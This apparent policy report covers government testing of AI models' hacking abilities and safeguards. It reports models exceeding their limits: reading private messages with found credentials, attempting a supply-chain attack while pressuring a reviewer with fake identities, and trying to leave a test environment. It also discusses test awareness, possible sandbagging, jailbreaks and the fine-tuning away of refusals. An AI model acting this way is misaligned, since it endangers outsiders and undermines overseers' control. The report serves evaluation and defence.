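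The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argued that OpenAI had trained away particular kinds of misbehaviour without fixing the underlying problem. That is possible, but part of the difference between Astra and Sol in UK AISI's test may be due to skill. The 29.2% figure is for completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. To separate willingness from skill, testers would need to compare how often each model began an attack.

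The same post gave UK AISI's figure as up to 12% in cases where it was unclear whether internet access was in scope. Both numbers depend on the task and the instructions, so neither is a general rate of misbehaviour. The rate is probably far lower in ordinary programming. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 times for Sol. Astra's cases included reading private messages with a login credential it had found.

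The December test, called Zero Energy, measured ability. UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network with help from SpecterOps, an American security firm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's defences. Unlike earlier simulations, this one had no planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held the company's research. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

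| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |

Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped early because of an unrelated technical fault. The samples are small, but a model that really succeeded 80% of the time would have only about a 7% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. The models also formed theories about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen any model do in its earlier simulations.

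UK AISI listed many limits besides the missing safeguards and human defenders. The network's computers ran automatic protection, but one of Windows' built-in defences was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and it had none of the old, forgotten equipment that most companies accumulate and that could have made an attack easier.

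The most important limit was an error in the router's settings, which let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking in from outside. The models still had no passwords. UK AISI said this amounted to starting from a network that an attacker had already entered, and it plans to test future models from both starting positions.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026) quoted UK AISI's advice to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That advice is reasonable for the attack the models carried out, since a larger budget, better tools or a human guide might have improved their results. It doesn't apply to breaking into the network from outside, because the router error let the models skip that stage.

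According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh similarly said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Help Net Security reported that he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. This seems fair, since many real networks are less secure than the simulated one.

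### Models that recognise a test

UK AISI considered *simulation awareness* the main limitation of its September result. Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were artificial and acted differently because of it. This could distort the result in either direction, since a model may behave unusually well if it thinks it is being watched, or attack its targets freely if it thinks they aren't real and no one will be hurt.

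Models can pick up real clues. In April 2026 UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a *sandbox*, a computing environment separated from other systems. Despite the institute's first countermeasures, OpenClaw identified it by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

The easiest sign to spot that a model suspects a test is a remark about it in the model's visible reasoning. Testers can compare runs that contain such remarks with runs that don't, and can repeat the task after removing giveaways such as invented company names. If the model's behaviour changes sharply, the original result is little guide to its behaviour in real use. But the absence of such remarks is weaker evidence that the model is unaware of the test for Astra than for older models, given what OpenAI found about Astra's control over its reasoning.

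A model that recognises a test of its abilities could also deliberately fail it. Nothing suggests that Astra did this in Zero Energy, where it succeeded every time. A surprisingly low score would be more suspicious, especially if the model did well on easier versions of the same task. Being able to fine-tune the model would help testers find out whether it had held back.

### Badly isolated test environments

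UK AISI had an accident of its own in July 2026. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

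Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 were affected. The nine are not independent evidence of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. Faulty separation between runs can therefore distort the results as well as endanger outsiders.

None of the agents escaped from the sandbox. UK AISI had left the internet open so that the agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The instructions named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits, but according to OpenAI, they didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, UK AISI had also set up the instructions wrongly, so the challenge looked unsolvable to the agent unless it went beyond the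 intended task.

The misbehaviour began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test machine. The team found this through general monitoring of the institute's systems, since nothing had been set up to watch the test itself. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert, but they could have intervened days earlier if they had been watching the agents' actions live. Unexpected outgoing traffic is the clearest sign of bad isolation, but a model may have already reached an outsider by the time someone sees it.

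In response, UK AISI tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring, and checked that agents could solve each challenge in the intended way. It ran the September test of Astra in a simulation and ran Zero Energy with the internet off. The router error in Zero Energy was much less dangerous because it gave the models too much access inside a sealed network and couldn't expose anyone else. The error shows up in the record of a run when the model reaches a protected system without first taking over the machines in front of that system.

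A model with no real internet access has more reason to suspect a test. Better isolation is still worth it with models this capable, because testers can investigate an odd result later but can't undo an attack on a stranger. Testers can recover some realism by copying the tools and websites a task needs onto the sealed network beforehand.

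## Testing an open-weight model

A government that tests an open-weight model without the developer's help has to do work that a closed model's developer would normally do, such as finding the right files, running them correctly and working out which settings give the best performance. Mistakes usually make the model look weaker than it is. CAISI described its procedure for testing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in some detail.

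### Getting the right copy

Two versions of a model can have nearly the same name but perform very differently. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 and an update, R1-0528, in May. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, R1 solved 16.7% and R1-0528 solved 35.5%, according to CAISI. A report that named the model only as "DeepSeek R1" could be wrong by a factor of two. Testers can prevent this by recording where and when they downloaded the files, along with a checksum, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents do.

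Developers also publish the same model at different levels of numerical precision. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory the model needs, so a model with 1 trillion parameters shrinks from about 2 terabytes to 1. This compression, a form of *quantisation*, can make a model slightly less accurate. CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to be serving that version to its own customers.

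To check that it was running the model properly, CAISI reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported on a set of graduate-level science questions and a mathematics contest. A tester who gets 70% where the developer got 90% has probably made a mistake. The check is less reassuring for long hacking tasks, in which small errors can build up over hundreds of steps. Z.ai had published no hacking scores for CAISI to reproduce.

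### Running the weights or using the developer's service

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers it controlled, rather than using Z.ai's service. It warned that tests of the service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. A service can have filters that the download lacks, and the developer can change the service during a test. The developer may also be able to read secret test questions sent to the service.

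Testing the service still makes sense if officials want to know what happens to people who use the developer's app. Someone planning an attack is more likely to download the weights, so a government worried about misuse should test those.

Until a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can test it only as a service. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The two institutes said they could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted. They estimated K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models.

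Rough test results before the developer releases the weights are more useful to defenders than precise results a month later. Repeating the main tests on the downloaded weights would still be sensible, since a hosted copy can differ from them.

### Bringing out what the model can do

Small choices in how a test is run can change a score. On the mathematics tests, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt from Z.ai with instructions to explain its answer, state it exactly and give a confidence level. Without the prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower. The prompt contained no mathematics, so it probably helped the model present its answers in a form the marking program could read.

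Hacking tests involve many more such choices, because the model needs tools and a program that passes its commands to a computer. For nearly all of these longer tests, CAISI used the same basic program, in which the model reasons, takes an action, sees the result and continues. Using one program for every model simplifies the comparison, but it could disadvantage a model whose developer trained it with different tools.

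CAISI also limits how much text each model can process. It counts *weighted tokens*:

weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

Suppose a model writes 400,000 tokens while working on a task. It reads 1 million tokens of new material, but its total input is 10 million because it rereads the conversation at every step. Its weighted total is 400,000 + 230,000 + 200,000, or 830,000. That is within CAISI's limit of 1 million for its harder hacking puzzles, but over its limit of 500,000 for one of its programming tests.

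Testing models with equal token budgets shows which one does more with the same amount of work. A government concerned about misuse would ideally also compare them on equal spending, to see what an attacker could do with a fixed amount of money.

CAISI tested versions of the closed models, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with their outer filters switched off. If the filters had stayed on, blocked requests would have counted as failures and GLM-5.2 would have seemed closer to the American models than it was. But this means the comparison is with versions the public can't use. All the models, open and closed, kept their trained refusals.

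Refusals can distort the scores of open models too. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 scored 29% on a test of finding, reproducing and fixing software bugs, while the related GLM-5.3 Flash scored 74%, according to Mistral figures reproduced in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). GLM-5.3 did well in other hacking tests, so it is unlikely to be that much worse at the work itself, and it may have refused many of the tasks. If so, the 29% score is far below its real ability. A tester could check by reading the records of the failed attempts.

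On 8 July, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit flaws in Chrome. Two weeks later, CAISI's joint assessment with UK AISI scored it at 24%. Neither publication explains the difference, so a gap of two or three points between models on this test is weak evidence of a difference in ability.

### Checking whether the safeguards survive

CAISI first tested GLM-5.2's safeguards as released. It wrote 30 hacking requests with an obviously malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. Publicly available *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to bypass refusals, tended to make the model's answers less detailed. But the model refused none of the 10 ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building working exploits without any stated criminal purpose.

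Kimi K3 showed a similar pattern. When Mistral gave several open models malicious hacking requests from three public tests, K3 refused 94% of them. Yet UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated network. Refusal rates depend heavily on how testers phrase the requests, so they mean little without examples.

CAISI also ran these tests only on the unaltered model, although it pointed out that people can remove the refusals from a downloaded model, for example by directly editing the part that produces them. Its safeguard results therefore show only how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts.

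A fuller check would compare the model before and after fine-tuning. Testers would train a copy to stop refusing, then give the original and the copy the same dangerous requests and the same general exam. Suppose the original refuses 95 of 100 requests and scores 80 on the exam. If the copy refuses 5 and scores 78, the safeguards were easy to remove and the model lost almost none of its general ability. If the copy's exam score falls to 40, it still complies but is much less useful to an attacker.

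How difficult the safeguards are to remove also matters. Safeguards that a student can strip out in an afternoon protect far less than ones that take a skilled team several weeks, so testers should record how much data, computing power and expertise they used. They also need to guard the altered copy closely, because it may be more dangerous than anything the developer published.

### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi

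CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese open-weight models. The four below cover DeepSeek and Kimi.

| Models tested | Published | Main comparison models | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek's models | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones |
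| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind the leading American models |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | 23 July 2026 | Leading American models, GLM-5.2 | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, far behind the leaders |

**DeepSeek, 2025.** The first evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies. In CAISI's hijacking tests, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents running on the leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords in the simulation. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

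CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance, and that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

**Kimi K2 Thinking** came out on 6 November 2025. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. That fits the results on Cybench, where both models solved 40% of the tasks, but not those on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, where Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7% in English, so an English-only evaluation would have missed most of the censorship.

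CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics. It was much weaker at difficult hacking puzzles, scoring 32%, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of the puzzles.

To combine the results, CAISI used a method from educational testing called *item response theory*. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance of success is

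p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI used all the results together to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability, and a better chance of solving easier ones. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, and about 60% of those that V4 Pro has a one-in-ten chance of solving.

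V4 Pro's score put it close to GPT-5, which was eight months older. The method weights all five subjects equally, so readers can learn little from this score about any one of them. The separate hacking scores are more useful to someone worried about hacking.

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack, in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. Four closed models that were already publicly available had completed the same simulation before K3, and the best of them succeeded in 6 or 7 out of 10 attempts.

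### Objections to the framing and the comparisons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". The phrase "adversary AI" soon appeared in foreign coverage, including South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. A government office that both promotes American companies and evaluates their rivals has an obvious conflict of interest.

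President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. But the plan doesn't explain why the evaluation compared DeepSeek's open models mainly with the best American closed ones. The scores CAISI published in December 2025 allow a comparison with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

| Test | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Best American model |
|---|---|---|---|
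| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 42.2% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 49.5% | 40.0% | 73.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 42.6% | 54.8% | 66.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 71.2% | 79.3% | 86.9% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 72.9% | 77.6% | 91.9% |

DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight tests CAISI listed and lost on the two hacking tests. A company choosing a model to run on its own servers couldn't have used GPT-5, which is closed, so the conclusion that DeepSeek trails would have misled it about much of its work. For a government asking which country has the most capable AI, the best closed model is the right comparison.

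The choice of American models also matters for safety claims. Hansen (2025) pointed out that CAISI left out xAI's Grok, which had produced misinformation and hateful language. Adding Grok couldn't have lowered the best American score for ability, but it might have worsened the American average for safety. The 2025 results are therefore good evidence about the four American models CAISI tested, but weaker evidence about American AI in general.

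Another difficulty is that an open model's safeguards depend partly on who hosts it. In the safeguard tests for its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI left the closed models' filters on and added none to the open models. This fairly represents what people get if they run an open model themselves, but a business that uses the same model through a host with good filters could see much better results.

DeepSeek's own tests of V4 Pro gave a different result from CAISI's, putting it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI replied that it had chosen its tests in advance, not based on the results. Two of its tests were also private or semi-private. This is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but it doesn't prove that CAISI's tests are more representative than DeepSeek's, and outsiders can't inspect the private test that CAISI built.

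CAISI has also published findings that don't support the Secretary's message. In 2025 it found DeepSeek more expensive than a comparable American model, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. It also reported that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. The measurements therefore seem more trustworthy than some of the language officials have used to announce them.

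### What the tester lacks without the developer

The main disadvantage of testing an open-weight model only after its release is the lost time, since attackers can start as soon as the testers do. CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model came out.

The testers also know little about the training data. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K2 Thinking, *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, lists how Moonshot collected and labelled the data as "undisclosed". DeepSeek has revealed more. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but it didn't make clear which data it had gathered itself and which came from existing public collections.

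Without the training data, testers can't check whether a model has already seen their questions. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, where Opus 4.6 had scored 79%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs into other languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The gap might be so much smaller on the public test because GLM-5.2 had already seen the questions. GLM-5.2 might also be worse at translating programs. A developer willing to search its training data for the public questions could help testers find out which explanation is right.

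Earlier versions of the model would help too. Testers could use checkpoints from training to see when a dangerous skill appeared. If they had a copy that never learned to refuse, they wouldn't need to remove the refusals, which might damage the model's other abilities.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can train the model as an attacker might. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025, and described the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a method they called *malicious fine-tuning*. For biology, they rewarded the model for succeeding at tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag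 exercises with programming tools.

The altered gpt-oss models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. The researchers thought gpt-oss might slightly increase the biology capabilities available from open-weight models but would not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

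OpenAI asked outside experts, including the non-profit evaluator METR, to review the method, and adopted many of their recommendations. The reviewers mainly assessed OpenAI's plans and evidence, a less independent check than repeating the training themselves. No government appears to have taken part before the release. CAISI used gpt-oss in its DeepSeek evaluation the following month, but only as a comparison model.

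The tests were still much more informative than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting refusals. OpenAI had the computing power and training expertise to make a serious attempt, probably better than most attackers could have managed at the time. Later training methods may do better.

The comparison with o3 also can't show how much a release adds to what people can already download. By CAISI's figures, gpt-oss solved 49.5% of Cybench without malicious fine-tuning, while DeepSeek R1-0528, which was already public, solved 35.5%. Solving puzzles is very different from attacking a defended network, so this gap doesn't mean OpenAI was wrong to release gpt-oss. But a developer should compare its model with the best open alternatives in every dangerous subject, as well as with a closed model it considers safe.

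A government could join this kind of test without needing OpenAI's training equipment. Government experts could choose the dangerous tasks, keep some of them secret, and grade the altered model's work, while the developer's engineers did the training. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what result would delay the release.

### Mistral Large 4 and the three-week window

A developer could give governments time to test a model by offering it as a service before publishing the weights. The French company Mistral opened its largest model, Mistral Large 4, as a service on 6 October 2026. The weights were due on 27 October, according to *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026). That left governments three weeks to test the service through an ordinary account or ask Mistral for better access.

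Mistral said it would give cybersecurity experts and government authorities a version with fewer safety restrictions, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* reported that Mistral was testing the model with "state authorities" until the weights came out. Neither article named the authorities.

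Stanciuc reported on 29 October that the weights were on Hugging Face. She also wrote that early testers, whom Mistral described only as governments and enterprises, had wanted more control over how long the model reasons. Mistral responded by adding low and medium reasoning settings.

At least one government probably used the model during the interval. But the feedback sounds like a customer's request and doesn't show whether officials tested the model for dangerous abilities. Mistral sells to governments, so a government "tester" could have been a ministry deciding whether to buy. No named government had published a test of the preview by the time the weights came out.

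Even a thorough test in early October would have examined an earlier version of Large 4 than the one Mistral published. Mistral kept training the model for three more weeks, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, rose from 28% to 41%. The company said the model had also become much better at defending computer systems. That work includes finding and reproducing flaws, which is useful to attackers as well, so a government that cleared the preview might have underestimated the published model.

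Mistral reported that the final model refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, up from about 95% for the preview. It found lower refusal rates for every other open model in its comparison, including 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mistral ran these tests itself, on unaltered weights.

A government that runs a model's weights on its own machines also has to contain the model itself, rather than rely on the developer to do it. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that the company had prevented it.

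A developer could make such a window more useful by finishing training first and giving the testers the exact weights it plans to publish, along with a version that doesn't refuse requests. If it wants to keep training, it could at least set aside the last week for repeating the most important tests on the final model. Governments that tested the October preview can still run the same tasks on the published weights to find out how much the extra training changed.

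## Acting on what a test finds

Suppose testers send a model 50 requests for working attack code. It refuses all 50 with its safeguards on, but answers 40 well once the testers find a way past them. If the model is closed and unreleased, its developer can strengthen the filters or postpone the launch. If customers are already using it, the developer can still change it or switch it off the same day. A developer about to publish weights can also postpone, but filters on its own servers won't affect the copies that people download. Once the weights are public, the developer can change the version offered for download, but not the copies people already have.

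Blocking the bypass matters much less for an open-weight model, because people who have the weights can train the refusals away. Its developer should assume that attackers will get those 40 answers whether or not it blocks this bypass.

| Response | Where it can work | Cost | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better filters | Closed, before or after release | Staff time; more harmless requests blocked | Bypasses nobody has found yet |
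| Vetted users only | Closed, before or after; open, before | Checking users; shutting out some defenders | Stolen accounts and leaks |
| Delay | Both, before | Lost sales | The flaw itself |
| Withdrawal | Closed, after | Every user loses the model | Other models with the same ability |
| Filtering training data | Open, before | Little if planned; a new training run if not | Cheap retraining by attackers |
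| Tamper-resistant training | Open, before | Extra training; possible loss of useful skills | Longer or better attacks |
| Holding weights back | Open, before | No copies for researchers and businesses | Other open models |
| New version | Open, after | Further training | Old copies |
| Removal by hosts | Open, after | Honest users lose access too | Private copies |
| Warning defenders | All four cases | Time; the risk of tipping off attackers | Systems that nobody can fix |

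### Repairs to closed models

OpenAI and Anthropic both described repairs in posts published on 12 September 2025. OpenAI said it took no more than one business day to fix the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. It runs the product itself, so it didn't have to wait for customers to install an update.

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI made engineering changes, corrected how it enforced some of its policies and retrained some of the classifiers that filter requests and answers. It also corrected settings that had let harmful material through without any check.

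Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on Anthropic's classifiers. The two institutes tested several versions with models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found flaws both before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them individually. But one was a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets a model to give many kinds of harmful answer, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards because a patch would not have stopped similar methods. The testers had recently found another universal jailbreak, which Anthropic was still using to improve its defences when it published the post.

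Neither company said how often the attacks worked before and after the repairs, which would be the best evidence of improvement. NIST (2025) said the companies had made concrete improvements as a result of CAISI's work, but referred readers to the companies' posts for details. The UK AI Security Institute did the same. OpenAI did report that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary user would probably have lost their account before developing such an attack.

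### Delay and vetted access

If a developer can't finish a repair before the planned launch, it can delay the release or limit it to vetted users. A delay costs sales, but it gives engineers time to make the repair and testers time to check it. Vetted access lets some useful work continue in the meantime.

Anthropic released one model as two products on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards the company had used. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

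With fewer filters, Anthropic has to rely more on its partners to protect their accounts and supervise their staff. Vetting also tends to favour large, well-known organisations, so a small water company might never get the tool that a bank uses to find its security weaknesses.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after the launch, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone in response to a US government order. The order was a letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed on 12 June, and a US official confirmed that his department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

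Officials had spent hours that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked Americans too. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

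The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is an export regulation that lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain foreign military-intelligence users. But that regulation applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered people of every foreign nationality.

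The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or code, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has exported the model to them. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

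Export controls might fit open-weight models better before the weights are public, because giving someone the weights probably counts as releasing the technology. Once the weights are public, the controls might not apply, since the regulations exempt widely disseminated software.

The finding came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios reported that Amazon called administration officials about this on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies contacted the administration before the shutdown.

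Anthropic argued the finding was minor. It said Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research.

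The administration thought Anthropic was taking the problem too lightly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An administration official also said that no other model had reached Mythos's level. Officials may therefore have worried more about what a better bypass would release than about what Amazon obtained from Fable.

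Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said CAISI was responsible for such assessments within the department. Other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision, and he said the rules did not require them to.

S&P Global's account of the hearing gives no results from that evaluation. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards that the Commerce Secretary had acted against. On the public evidence, Amazon's bypass was too minor to justify shutting out every user, although the government may have had evidence it didn't share.

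Testing before the launch had not prevented the dispute. The US government and UK AISI had both helped attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before it, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection.

**The end of the suspension.** Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, saying that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 organisations regained access. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because the government could approve its users by name.

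On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. In his letter, he cited Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Kessler later told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route in the June executive order.

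Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When that happens, Fable's users get their answer from the weaker Opus 4.8.

The suspension showed that a government can get a closed model off the market within hours. It also took a security tool away from defenders, and more than 100 security researchers objected. According to Anthropic, other models that could do the same work remained available. One of those was Kimi K2.7, whose maker, Moonshot, publishes the weights of most of its models.

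### Agreeing in advance on what counts as serious

Much of the dispute over Fable was about how serious a bypass has to be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and has asked for comments on it. The scale rates a bypass on how much more it lets the user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it.

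Amazon's bypass would get a low score for the first of these if Anthropic's comparisons are right. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that makes its own incident look minor, so governments shouldn't simply adopt the company's version. But it would help a great deal to agree on some scale beforehand, because definitions are hard to settle during an incident. According to Axios' source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat.

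For an open-weight model, the comparison with existing tools matters most. If attackers can remove the model's refusals, it makes little difference how hard it is to find a bypass.

### Building safeguards into open weights

A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse the 40 dangerous requests, but outsiders can usually undo that training within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the weights. A more durable approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material.

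*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach. The researchers came from UK AISI, the University of Oxford and the non-profit research group EleutherAI. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For one model they left the text unfiltered, and for the others they removed documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons.

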